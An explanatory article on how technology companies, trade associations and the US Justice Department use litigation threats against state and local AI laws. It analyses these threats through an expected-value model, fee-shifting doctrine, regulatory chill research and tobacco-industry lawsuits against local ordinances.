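# Litigation threats as a tool for deterring AI safety regulation

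## Who threatens to sue over AI laws, and what a threat consists of

A litigation threat is a stated or implied intention to sue a government if it adopts or enforces a rule. In the United States, technology companies, their trade associations and the federal Justice Department have all made such threats against states that regulate artificial intelligence. The threats target subnational governments, such as states, counties and cities, because Congress has passed no general AI law and states have written most of the rules that AI companies face.

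### The laws in dispute

Four state laws come up repeatedly. Three set safety rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups those three together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

- California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to write and publish safety protocols. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, called it a light-touch law, because every frontier developer already publishes protocols of that sort.
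- New York's RAISE Act requires published safety frameworks and a report to the state within 72 hours of discovering an incident of critical harm. It also sets up a new oversight office, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).
- Illinois SB 315 goes further and makes large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year from 2028.
- Colorado's SB 24-205, which the state has since replaced, required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by software that helps decide things like who gets a job.

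The Colorado law belongs to a much larger group of rules about particular uses of AI, such as chatbots for children, hiring software, faked nude images and labels on synthetic media. These rules face different legal objections from rules about the safety of advanced models. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a child clearly raises free speech issues, while a duty to report a safety incident does so less obviously. A single statute can contain both kinds of rule. Connecticut's SB 5 covers frontier models, AI companions, hiring software and content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). So a reported challenge to "an AI law" may have nothing to do with the safety of advanced models.

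### Preemption, early lawsuits and the chilling effect

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. It is express when it is written into the higher law. In June 2026, for example, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Preemption is implied when the higher law does not mention it and a court infers it. If a federal agency forbade developers to publish something that a state ordered them to publish, a court would apply the federal rule. State law can also preempt local law, as when a legislature bars cities from passing their own gun ordinances. A president generally cannot preempt state law by executive order, and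 Bullock notes that President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws did not purport to.

A pre-enforcement suit asks a court to block a law before it has been applied to the plaintiff. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed one against Minnesota on 27 July 2026 over a ban on software that lets users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. The ban carried penalties of up to $500,000 and was due to take effect on 1 August.

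xAI first sought a preliminary injunction, a court order suspending a law while the case about it proceeds. Constitutional cases can run for years, so this early order often matters more to both sides than the final judgment. A judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning, the harm it would suffer in the meantime, and the interests of the other side and the public. The decision may depend little on the constitutional question. According to the docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial judge refused the injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court put the ban on hold four weeks later, before any court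 had finally decided whether it was valid.

A chilling effect occurs when a government drops, weakens or delays a rule because it expects a legal challenge, whether or not the rule is lawful. For example, a city council might shelve a chatbot ordinance because its attorney predicts a lawsuit, even if a judge would have upheld the ordinance. Industry lobbyists also use the phrase when a law discourages companies. Hedger (2025), in *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request*, warned of a chilling effect on AI research in New York if the governor signed the RAISE Act.

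### How explicit a threat can be

Few organisations write "we will sue you" to a governor. The usual forms, from the least to the most explicit, are these:

1. Testimony that a bill is unconstitutional. A witness tells a committee about a legal defect and leaves legislators to work out who might take it to court.
2. A veto-request letter, which reaches the governor once the legislature has passed the bill and one person's decision remains.
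3. A letter from counsel. When Arkansas passed a social media bill restricting teenagers, the governor heard from Carl Szabo, vice president and counsel of the trade association NetChoice, as reported in MediaPost's *Arkansas Governor Urged To Veto Bill Restricting Teens From Social Media*. The argument resembles that of a lobbyist's letter, but the signature belongs to a lawyer.
4. A government unit with a mandate to sue. The Attorney General created one in January 2026, the AI Litigation Task Force, and gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in a memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).
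5. A filed complaint. This is a lawsuit against one state and a threat to every other state considering the same rule. Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, used it that way, asking California's governor to veto a bill on social media warning labels and pointing out that NetChoice was already suing Colorado over a similar law.

The clearest AI example comes from NetChoice, which represents online businesses. It testified against Connecticut's SB 5 on 3 March 2026, and on 6 May, after the bill had passed, it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto. NetChoice (2026) argued that the bill's rules on AI companions and personalised feeds would force companies to find out every user's age, and that federal courts had repeatedly found such requirements constitutionally suspect. It then listed permanent injunctions it had won in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, and told Lamont that signing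 would expose Connecticut to "the same litigation risk and the same outcomes". The letter does not promise a suit, but it implies one, because NetChoice was the plaintiff in the cases it listed. NetChoice also raised the possibility that a second potential plaintiff, the AI Litigation Task Force, might target Connecticut.

Lamont signed the bill on 27 May. In *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, published on 2 June, the Office of Governor Ned Lamont (2026) said federal inaction had made the law necessary. It described age verification and parental permission for algorithmic feeds as central parts of the law. Those were among the provisions NetChoice had attacked most strongly. Later that month, the federal appeals court covering Ohio sided with that state on its social media law. Masnick and Gellis criticized the ruling on the technology blog Techdirt.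 Within seven weeks of the letter, one of the three cases it cited as precedents had therefore been decided in the state's favour.

The Connecticut wording is at the strong end. Lilly wrote that one provision of California's AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for minors, made the bill "ripe for First Amendment legal challenge". Hedger was milder about New York's RAISE Act. Free speech was the last of five objections, and the argument was that requiring a developer to describe how it will reduce the risk of critical harm compels it to speak. Bos (2026) made a practical case in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, without raising the prospect of a suit. She argued that frontier-model auditing does not yet exist as a profession and has no standards to audit against, yet a company that failed to comply would risk penalties of up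 to $3 million.

The evidence is four letters from one association, so any pattern is tentative, but litigation is most prominent in the letters where a bill affects children and speech and least prominent where it covers only frontier safety. Even in the Connecticut letter, NetChoice's complaint about the frontier section was that its definition of "catastrophic risk" is too vague, and it had no injunction to cite on that point. The likely reason is that its record in court comes from social media laws.

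The outcomes don't match the wording of the threats either. New York and Illinois enacted their bills. California's governor vetoed AB 1064, but technology companies and their coalitions had also spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's AI bills, according to an advocacy group quoted in WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. In Virginia, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sought a veto of HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI, arguing that nobody had properly studied how it would affect small businesses or fit with existing state law. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, citing the regulatory burden, according to Reed Smith's *Veto Means No New AI Regulation for the Data Center Capital*. A veto that follows a threatening letter is therefore weak evidence that the threat caused it.

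### Who can sue, and for what

Private parties generally cannot sue a state in federal court without its consent, so they sue the official who would enforce the law. This is why xAI's case names Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. They can ask for an injunction against enforcement and a declaration that the law is unlawful. They cannot normally collect damages from the state treasury this way, though a state that loses may have to pay the winner's legal fees.

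A single company such as xAI sues to protect itself and has to show that the law threatens it with harm. It has to sue under its own name, so xAI is now publicly linked to a challenge to a ban on fake nude images. xAI says it already prohibits such images and that the law also punishes lawful edits.

A trade association can spare its members that exposure by suing on their behalf. In a complaint filed on 29 April 2026 over Minnesota's warning labels for social media, NetChoice (2026) asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the labels against its "covered members" and to declare the provision unlawful. But a court may decide that an association cannot bring a claim for all its members because the claim depends on each member's circumstances. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's limits on personalised feeds for this kind of reason, as NetChoice acknowledged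 in its letter to Lamont.

Still, NetChoice sues often enough that governors have reason to take its letters seriously, though neither of the following examples involves an AI law. In November 2026 it sued New York over social media warning labels, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced the suit as a fight against compelled speech. Two weeks later, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reported a suit over a children's design code that takes effect at the start of 2027.

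Advocacy groups threaten to sue more to defend a principle than to protect a product. FIRE, a free speech organisation, objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that would make every chatbot user verify their age and would fine providers for "misleading" replies that lead to harm. Such a group can ask a court for the same orders as a company can, but only on behalf of someone the law would injure, such as a member or a client. Without such a person, it can still file a brief in another party's case.

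The Justice Department has more options. It can sue a state directly, as it did in summer 2026 over California's ban on Glock pistols, after one of its senior officials had threatened to, according to Zimmermann (2026), *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*. It can join a company's suit, as it did with xAI's case in Colorado. Or it can file a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's view without making the government a party. It did this in Minnesota, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (2026). The department argued that the state's nudify ban reached further than federal law on the same images, but took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction.

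### Pressures that travel with the lawsuit threat

Legislators rarely receive a lawsuit threat by itself. NetChoice's letter to Lamont also warned that Congress might soon override the state's work, and other letters warn that businesses will leave. Researchers on other industries have found it useful to separate such tactics. *Strategies to expand corporate autonomy* (Hoe, Weiger and colleagues, 2022) sorted the findings of 59 reviews of the tobacco, alcohol and sugary-drink industries, and counted lobbying, intimidation, litigation and preemption as distinct activities. Lobbying appeared in 27 of the reviews and litigation in 11.

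The federal government has sought to withhold part of its broadband grants, known as BEAD funds, from states with AI laws it considers onerous. Unlike a lawsuit, withholding a grant does not require persuading a court before the state loses anything. The state goes without the money and may have to sue to get it back. Bullock judged the funding restriction the part of the December 2025 order most likely to affect state legislation, particularly in poorer and more rural states.

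A threat to leave the market needs no legal argument either. Lilly predicted that many AI companies would drop their products for children if AB 1064 became law, and Bos predicted that frontier development would move to states more hospitable than Illinois. How seriously a legislature should take such a threat depends on how much the company would give up by leaving, not on whether the law is valid.

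Lobbying for a federal preemption statute targets states' power to regulate. A lawsuit can strike down a law only if the law has a legal flaw, and the legislature can often fix the flaw and try again. An act of Congress like the June 2026 draft would override state laws whether or not they had legal flaws, and states could not restore them by redrafting.

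## How a threatened lawsuit changes a government's decision

NetChoice's letter to Governor Lamont left Connecticut with a choice that smaller governments face with far less money: adopt the law and risk a suit, or drop it and save the expense. The strength of the legal case is only part of that choice. A town with a perfectly valid ordinance still has to pay lawyers to defend it, and the ordinance may sit suspended for years before the town wins. A short expected-value calculation shows how these costs combine. (An expected value is the average of the possible results, with each result weighted by its probability.)

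### The expected value of adopting a law

The calculation needs six quantities:

- V is the value of the law to the community, in dollars, if it takes effect on time and stays in force.
- q is the chance that somebody sues.
- p is the chance that the government loses the suit.
- d is the share of V that delay destroys even when the government wins, for example because a preliminary injunction suspended the law in the meantime.
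- D is what the government spends on its own defence.
- F is the fee award, meaning the challenger's legal bill, which a losing government may have to pay.

If nobody sues, the community gets V. If somebody sues and the government wins, the community gets (1 − d)V and pays D. If the government loses, the community gets nothing and pays both D and F. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

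Expected value of adopting = (1 − q)V + q[(1 − p)(1 − d)V − D − pF]

Dropping the law is worth zero, so a government that follows the formula adopts the law only when the result is positive.

A threat letter affects the decision mainly by raising q, the council's estimate of the probability that it will be sued. Before the letter arrives, a small town's council may think a suit unlikely because few companies watch what small towns do. The letter can also raise p, the council's estimate of the probability that it would lose, particularly if the letter lists injunctions against similar laws.

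### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A small town is considering an ordinance that would make landlords tell applicants when software has screened them. The town estimates that the ordinance is worth $200,000 to residents. A trade association then writes that the ordinance violates the First Amendment. The town attorney now thinks there is a 90% chance of a suit and a 30% chance of losing it. Even if the town won, the delay would destroy 30% of the ordinance's value. Defending the suit would cost $80,000, and if the town lost, it would also owe $150,000 for the association's legal fees.

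There is a 10% chance that nobody sues and the town gains the full $200,000. There is a 63% chance that it fights a lawsuit and wins, which leaves it $60,000 ahead after delay and legal costs, and a 27% chance that it loses, pays $230,000 and has no ordinance. The weighted average is a loss of $4,300, so on these numbers the town does better to drop the law, even though it would have a 70% chance of winning if sued.

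Changing one figure at a time shows where the pressure comes from:

| Change to the example | Expected value of adopting |
|---|---|
| None | −$4,300 |
| No letter, so the council puts the chance of a suit at 10% | +$177,300 |
| The law is worth $2 million | +$969,500 |
| Free counsel (D = 0) | +$67,700 |
| No fee award (F = 0) | +$36,200 |

The letter alone takes the ordinance from clearly worthwhile to slightly worse than having no ordinance. The government's size matters even more, because legal bills do not grow in proportion to population, and a big city or a state can absorb the cost of a suit that would stop a town. The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, since challengers usually spend more when more is at stake. With the other figures unchanged, the law breaks even at a value of about $208,000. Puyallup, Washington, and Marquette, Michigan, faced choices of this kind over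 tobacco rules. Free counsel, which some governments have since obtained as a matter of policy, is enough to make the ordinance worthwhile for the small town.

The formula leaves out risk aversion, precedent and politics, all of which matter in practice. Officials dislike risk, so a 27% chance of a $230,000 bill may frighten a council even when the average result is clearly positive. A town that wins also sets a precedent that makes the next town's ordinance safer, but the next town doesn't share the cost. Politics can push either way, because some officials gain from a public fight with a large company, while others welcome a lawyer's warning as an excuse to drop a bill they never liked.

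The value of the law is also harder to estimate for AI safety than for tenant screening. If California's reporting rules prevent a disaster, most of the people they protect live outside California. A legislature that counts only the benefits to its own residents will underestimate V, while its taxpayers bear all of D and F.

Finally, the formula assumes that a government fights the lawsuit to the end. The town could instead adopt the ordinance and repeal it the day a complaint arrives. In the example, that plan is worth about $20,000, more than either fighting or dropping the law. But passing an ordinance takes staff time and political effort, and a town that publicly backs down once will probably get another letter.

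### Why a money-losing threat can still be credible

A threat should worry a council only if the sender would actually sue, which often looks doubtful. A company might have to spend $300,000 to overturn an ordinance that would cost it $50,000 to obey. Economists call this a negative-expected-value suit because the plaintiff expects to spend more than it would gain from a judgment. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews six reasons why a defendant might pay to settle such a suit anyway, and several of them also apply to threats against governments.

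One reason a threatened lawsuit can work is that the defendant may have to spend money before the plaintiff does. *Nuisance Suits* (Rasmusen, 1996) describes a model by Rosenberg and Shavell in which the plaintiff files cheaply and can then wait, while the defendant must prepare an answer or lose by default. The defendant will pay up to the cost of that answer to end the case, even if both sides know the plaintiff would never go to trial. The model only partly fits suits against AI laws, because a challenger who wants a preliminary injunction has to produce a full brief and evidence at the start. Rasmusen also makes a related point that fits these suits better, which is that a plaintiff whose in-house lawyers draw a flat salary has already paid most of its costs, provided it has no better use for their time. A trade association that has already argued a point in three states can also reuse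 much of the work in a fourth.

Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, argues that a threat to sue can be credible even when litigating to judgment would cost the plaintiff more than it expects to win, because the costs are spread over stages. In his example, the plaintiff expects a judgment of 100, and each side must spend 140 to reach it, in two stages of 70. Once the plaintiff has spent the first 70, it will carry on, because spending another 70 wins it 100. From there, the plaintiff stands to net 30 by continuing, and the defendant stands to lose 170. If they settle halfway, at 100, the plaintiff more than recovers its first 70, so the suit is worth bringing.

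Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) replied in *Advantage Defendant* that the defendant has no reason to compromise. It can answer every demand with an offer of 30, which is all the plaintiff would net by continuing, or 31 to break the tie. A settlement of 30 doesn't cover the first 70 the plaintiff spends, so the plaintiff never files and the threat isn't credible.

Their reply is persuasive about suits for money, but less so about suits against regulations, where the plaintiff usually wants the rule struck down. Rasmusen listed benefits of suing other than the judgment itself, including delay, a preliminary injunction and a useful precedent. An injunction that suspends a rule for two years saves the company two years of compliance, even if it eventually loses. A favourable ruling on appeal may also protect it in other states. A suit that looks wasteful as a response to one town's ordinance can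 therefore be worthwhile once its effects across the country are counted.

Reputation has a similar effect. Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which counted threats to go to court as a form of litigation, distinguished repeat players, who use the courts regularly, from one-shotters, who rarely do. Repeat players can accept losing a case now if it helps shape the rules for later ones. Rasmusen similarly argued that a plaintiff who expects more disputes may take a loss on this one so that the next defendant believes its threat. NetChoice is a repeat player that expects to face dozens of legislatures, while a given town may deal with it only once.

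How much this advantage matters in court is unsettled. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a review of research that followed Galanter's article, concluded that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. But a threat can succeed without any advantage in court, as long as the recipient believes a suit will follow.

A threatened lawsuit has more effect when the government is unsure how strong the case is. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) describes a plaintiff with a weak case who sues in the hope of a payment it could never win at trial. Rasmusen explained that such a plaintiff can profit when the defendant cannot tell how weak the case is, because the defendant acts on its own estimate of the odds. Courts have decided few cases about frontier AI laws, so a town or state attorney has little basis for concluding that a threat is a bluff.

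These explanations aren't needed to account for the federal government's threats to sue. Rasmusen remarked that independent federal prosecutors had little incentive to drop weak cases, because the government had in effect approved their budgets in advance. The AI Litigation Task Force is similar in that its only job is to sue states over AI laws. The comparison is limited, though, because the task force's lawyers have superiors who can stop a case.

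### Who pays the challenger's lawyers

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Congress made an exception in 1976 with a law now at 42 U.S.C. § 1988. It allows a judge to award a reasonable fee to the prevailing party in several kinds of civil rights case, including suits under § 1983, the statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. Making the loser pay the winner's lawyers is called fee-shifting. The 1976 law helps people with good civil rights claims and little money find a lawyer, but a technology company with a First Amendment claim can use it too.

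The kind of claim determines whether a government risks a fee award:

- **Free speech.** A challenger who wins a First Amendment claim under § 1983 can ask for fees.
- **Interstate commerce.** The dormant Commerce Clause bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991), a trucker from Ohio objected to Nebraska's special taxes on out-of-state vehicles, and the justices held that such claims fit under § 1983. They can therefore carry fees.
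- **Preemption.** A claim that federal law displaces the state's law usually carries no fees, because the constitutional clause that makes federal law supreme doesn't itself give anyone a right. The U.S. Supreme Court said so in a 1989 case about a Los Angeles taxi company, but it also recognised an exception where the federal statute gives the challenger rights of its own. The company won on that basis, because federal labour law protected it from the city's interference in a strike.

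In *White Mountain Apache Tribe v. Williams*, a tribe and a logging company had defeated Arizona's taxes on reservation logging with a preemption argument. The trial judge awarded them $206,012.07 in attorney's fees, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the award because that type of preemption claim did not support one. A company with a good preemption argument therefore has a reason to also plead a speech or commerce claim, which can support a fee award.

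Section 1988 also does not let the United States collect attorney's fees, so a state that loses to the Justice Department over an AI law owes nothing under that section for the department's lawyers. This is the F = 0 case in the table, where the small town's result rises to +$36,200. The state still pays for its own defence, and an injunction may still block its law for years. The fee risk returns if a private company joins the government's suit or the government joins a company's.

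San Francisco's mobile phone ordinance shows how the risk of having to pay an opponent's legal fees can end a law, even if no judge orders the payment. In 2010 the city required shops to display each phone's radiation level, and the wireless trade association CTIA sued within weeks. By May 2011 the city had put the rule on indefinite hold. It risked losing the case and having to pay CTIA's legal fees, according to Physics Today's *San Francisco backtracks on disclosure of cell phone radiation* (2011). The city then amended the ordinance, lost in a federal appeals court in 2012 and gave up in 2013.

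Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Settlement of Lawsuit*, the city accepted a permanent injunction and stopped litigating, and in return CTIA waived its fees. The supervisors approved it by ten votes to one. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that Supervisor David Campos told colleagues that refusing could cost the city more than half a million dollars, and Silicon UK described his support for the deal as reluctant. The city had already lost on appeal by then, so the threat of fees probably affected when it gave up more than whether it would.

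A government sued over a law can now avoid paying the challengers' legal fees by repealing the law before a final judgment, even if a court has already temporarily blocked it. Virginia used to suspend the driving licences of people who failed to pay court fines. Some of them sued, and in December 2018 a federal judge ordered the state not to enforce the statute against them while the case continued. The legislature repealed the statute in April 2020, before any trial. The repeal made the case moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide, so it ended without a judgment. The drivers asked for their fees, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2 in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a plaintiff prevails only when a court conclusively resolves the claim and grants lasting relief. A preliminary injunction does not meet that standard because it rests on a prediction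 of who will win.

The Court had ruled in 2001 that a plaintiff cannot recover attorney's fees when a suit only prompts the government to change course. *Lackey* extended that result to plaintiffs who already held a court order. Justice Jackson, in dissent, counted eleven federal appeals courts that had taken the opposite view. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), also noted that the circuits had been unanimous.

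The drivers warned that governments would lose an early ruling and then repeal the law to avoid paying the challengers' legal fees. The majority thought this speculative. It reasoned that a claim for damages survives repeal, and that a government that merely stops a practice must show that it clearly won't resume it. Neither point offers much protection to a company suing a state over an AI law, because the company generally cannot get damages from a state and repealing a statute is usually enough to end the case. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act after xAI had sued. Cities are more exposed because they lack the states' immunity from damages, and even a token award can make the challenger a prevailing party.

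*Lackey* therefore makes adopting a law less risky for a state. The state can defend the law through the preliminary injunction stage, learn how a judge views it, and repeal it without paying F if that view is unfavorable. The same rule makes surrender more tempting after an early loss, because an appeal puts the fee award back at stake. It probably does little to reduce the number of industry suits. A civil rights lawyer told Law360, in *Is The 'Prevailing Party' Over For Civil Rights Attys?*, that the ruling now affects which cases the lawyer's firm can afford to take, but a trade association funded by members' dues doesn't face that constraint.

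### Three forms of chill

The longest-running research on how governments react to legal threats is in international investment law. More than 3,000 treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a country before a panel of private arbitrators, a system called investor-state dispute settlement. The panels cannot strike down a law, but they can order compensation, sometimes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. American courts can block a state law but rarely award damages against a state, yet officials behave comparably under both systems. *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) distinguished three forms of what this literature calls regulatory chill.

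Officials can weaken a rule before anybody threatens to sue. They consider possible disputes from the first draft and never write the bolder version. Tienhaara called this internalization chill and described the evidence for it as limited and mixed. Côté interviewed Canadian federal regulators and found that most knew little about investment claims, which suggests little self-censorship. Van Harten and Scott interviewed provincial officials and found that ministries had changed how they made decisions, with government lawyers playing a central part.

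The two findings may be compatible, because lawyers can remove a risk from a draft before the regulator learns of it. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, which summarizes the provincial interviews, quotes a former Ontario minister who expected civil servants and lawyers to sort out such concerns before a proposal reached the minister's office. The interviewees also recalled an act that went ahead despite a threat, though most doubted it would have without overwhelming public support.

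The formula above describes threat chill, in which a government retreats from a particular measure after a particular warning. Tienhaara's example is Indonesia, which allowed open-pit mining in protected forests after mining companies threatened arbitration. Tienhaara argued that even a government acting in good faith has reason to fear arbitration, contrary to what defenders of the treaties say, because officials have little time, cannot predict how arbitrators will rule, and may face a large legal bill even if they win. Officials who know little about investment law are easier to frighten because they are less likely to spot a bluff.

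In the third form, cross-border chill, a government waits to see how a case against another government turns out. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought claims against Australia and Uruguay over their cigarette packaging laws, and New Zealand put off its own plain-packaging law until the Australian dispute was over. Philip Morris lost both cases, but Tienhaara argues that the years of delay in other markets could be worth more than the cost of the suits. Uruguay's government acknowledged that it could not have afforded its defence without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg, which makes it a real example of the D = 0 row of the table.

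The tactic does not always succeed. Dow AgroSciences sued Canada over Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide and asked for only C$2 million, less than such a case usually costs to bring. Several observers concluded that the suit was really aimed at other provinces and cities considering bans. The case settled, and Tienhaara found no sign that it had held back pesticide rules in Canada.

A government can rationally wait for another to regulate first. The first one bears the legal costs of finding out how likely a challenge is to succeed, and the others learn the answer for free. If every legislature waits, however, no court will rule on the question. The incentive to wait is probably stronger among American states than among countries, because an arbitration award binds only the parties, while a federal appeals court's ruling binds every state in its region.

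### Why chill is hard to measure

To measure a chilling effect, a researcher has to know which rules a government would have adopted without the threat. Bills that nobody introduced leave no record. When a committee weakens a bill, researchers can compare the two versions, but the legal advice that led to the change is often confidential.

Officials who do talk have reasons to give a slanted account of their decisions. Tienhaara noted that few will admit to abandoning a good policy out of fear of a claim. Other officials may blame the lawyers for a choice they made for other reasons. San Francisco is unusual because a supervisor publicly stated the price.

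The effect of a threatened lawsuit is also hard to isolate because the lobbying and exit warnings that accompany it reinforce it, and it reinforces them. When Australia proposed plain packaging, the tobacco industry ran advertisements telling voters that the law would waste their taxes on litigation. Counting lawsuits would not separate the effect of the legal threat from that of the advertising.

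Counting lawsuits also misses governments that back down early, because they never appear in court records. The cases that researchers can see come disproportionately from governments that were willing to fight, so researchers can infer little from a high win rate among them about the laws that others dropped. For reasons like these, Tienhaara (2010) argued in *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration* that the subject needs the methods of political scientists more than those of lawyers. In practice, researchers have used interviews and detailed case studies, which critics often dismiss as anecdotes.

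Even a perfect count of abandoned rules would not measure the harm, because some of those rules would have been unlawful. A council that drops an unconstitutional ordinance after a lawyer's letter has saved its residents money. Threats do harm when the government would probably have won, as in the hypothetical town with a 70% chance of winning, and identifying those cases requires judging how a lawsuit that never took place would have ended.

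## Tobacco: lawsuits against local smoking and sales rules

American towns and cities began restricting smoking in the late 1970s, and the tobacco industry has fought them in court ever since, often through restaurant associations, vending machine companies or smokers' groups that it funded. Cigarette sales in any one town hardly mattered to a national company, but a town's rules could spread. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, noted that the strongest restrictions usually appeared in local ordinances before state laws.

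### Twenty-eight challenged ordinances

Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz (2004), in *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, collected lawsuits that opponents had filed or threatened against American local governments between 1987 and 2003. They searched tobacco company documents that had once been secret, newspapers, court decisions and a database kept by an anti-smoking group, and they interviewed city attorneys and health advocates. They settled on 28 communities:

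- Fourteen ordinances survived.
- Courts overturned nine, seven of them on preemption grounds.
- Four governments amended or rescinded their ordinances to avoid the lawsuit. Two of the four weakened them only slightly.
- One case was still pending in September 2003.

In most of the suits, the industry argued implied preemption, claiming that a state smoking law implicitly barred towns from adopting stricter rules. It lost or dropped 16 of these 27 cases, about 60%. It won none of its equal protection claims, which accused a town of arbitrarily treating similar businesses differently. It did best where a state statute expressly reserved tobacco regulation to the state.

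In 15 of the 28 cases, the researchers found conclusive proof that the tobacco industry supported the plaintiffs through funding, front groups or lawyers. The industry usually kept its role quiet, but it sometimes announced that it was paying, which warned small councils how much money the other side had.

The article's subtitle, "the industry usually loses in court", is accurate, but a 40% chance of losing is still a serious risk for a council, and higher than the 30% facing the hypothetical town in the worked example above. The 40% is only a rough guide to the true odds, because the researchers picked cases that represented the industry's most common legal strategies rather than a random sample.

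A bigger limitation is that all 28 communities had already passed an ordinance, so the four retreats show only how often governments back down after adopting a rule. Many more could have backed down earlier. The sample also omits ordinances that nobody challenged in court, such as the smoke-free rules in several New Jersey towns.

Nixon and colleagues also left out suits over tobacco advertising, which depended on a federal statute that expressly preempted local rules. Those cases would have been the closest match to the free speech claims that technology companies now bring against states. The 60% figure comes almost entirely from disputes about how to read state statutes, so it can't be used to predict how a First Amendment challenge to an AI law would end.

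### Four towns that chose differently

Puyallup, Washington, a city of 27,000 people, passed the state's first local smoke-free ordinance in August 1994. It covered restaurants but not bars. All seven council members supported the proposal at first, but the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds persuaded three of them to vote against it. After it passed 4–3, the company paid one of Seattle's largest law firms to sue on behalf of nine restaurant owners, who argued that Washington's Clean Indoor Air Act barred cities from going beyond state rules.

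The city attorney had reviewed the state rules and found nothing that stopped the city. The council agreed, but it expected the industry to appeal any defeat for years, and no health organisation offered money or lawyers. In December, a month after the suit arrived, the council voted 6–1 to repeal the ordinance. To end the suit, it also agreed that the city would pay the challengers' legal fees if it ever passed another ordinance that violated the state act. A dispute over state law alone wouldn't normally trigger the federal fee-shifting rule, so the settlement exposed Puyallup to a new financial risk.

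The Michigan Restaurant Association, which was receiving tobacco money, threatened to sue Marquette, Michigan, a city of 22,000 people, while the city was considering a smoking ban. The association also predicted that restaurant sales would drop by about 20%. The city went ahead in July 1997 with a ban covering workplaces, restaurants and most public places. The association sued in December 1998, together with the state chamber of commerce and six restaurants. A judge struck down the restaurant provisions in January 1999 because state law gave restaurants a right to set aside smoking seats. An appeals court agreed in 2001, and the Michigan Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2002.

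Marquette spent about $80,000 on its whole defence, less than $4 per resident. Nixon and colleagues thought Puyallup's council had probably overestimated the expense. By the expected-value formula, an $80,000 defence with a 40% chance of losing and no fee award is worthwhile if residents value the ordinance at more than about $133,000, or $5 each in a city of Puyallup's size. This ignores the harm from delay, but the case for giving up still looks weak.

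The challengers had attacked only Marquette's restaurant rules, so the city's smoking ban in other workplaces stayed in force after it lost. The case also clarified for other Michigan governments what state law allowed, and two county health boards soon introduced workplace rules that left out bars and restaurants. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman et al., 2025) counts 20 local smoke-free workplace laws passed in Michigan between 2002 and 2019.

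East Brunswick, New Jersey, successfully defended its ban on cigarette vending machines in court. The town council passed the ban unanimously in July 1990, and several vending companies sued, reportedly with the tobacco industry's money. They argued that only the state could regulate the machines because it taxed the cigarettes sold from them. The trial judge agreed. The town appealed, partly because its part-time attorney had offered to handle the case through his private firm at a discount. Health groups supplied information and filed supporting briefs. An appeals court reversed the ruling, reasoning that two governments may regulate the same subject as long as their rules do not actually conflict. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in March 1994, more than three and a half years after the council's vote.

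In the year after that decision, New Jersey towns passed 153 ordinances on youth access to tobacco or indoor smoking, up from 19 the year before. Nixon and colleagues credited the ruling for the jump and contrasted New Jersey with Washington, where Puyallup's surrender deterred other communities from regulating smoking in restaurants. The ruling probably mattered, since it removed the main legal doubt about such ordinances. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one state, and other pressures were growing at the same time. A 1992 federal law, for example, threatened to withhold some funds from states that let minors buy tobacco.

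Health advocates asked Washington's attorney general for a formal opinion on whether the state's Clean Indoor Air Act preempted local smoking rules, but she declined to give one, and the question stayed open. Researchers have since reached opposite answers from the same federal database. Mowery and colleagues did not include Washington among the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001, while Chakraborty and colleagues counted it as preempting them throughout 1999–2021. Thirteen Washington localities passed smoke-free workplace laws anyway, the first of them in 2005, eleven years after Puyallup gave up.

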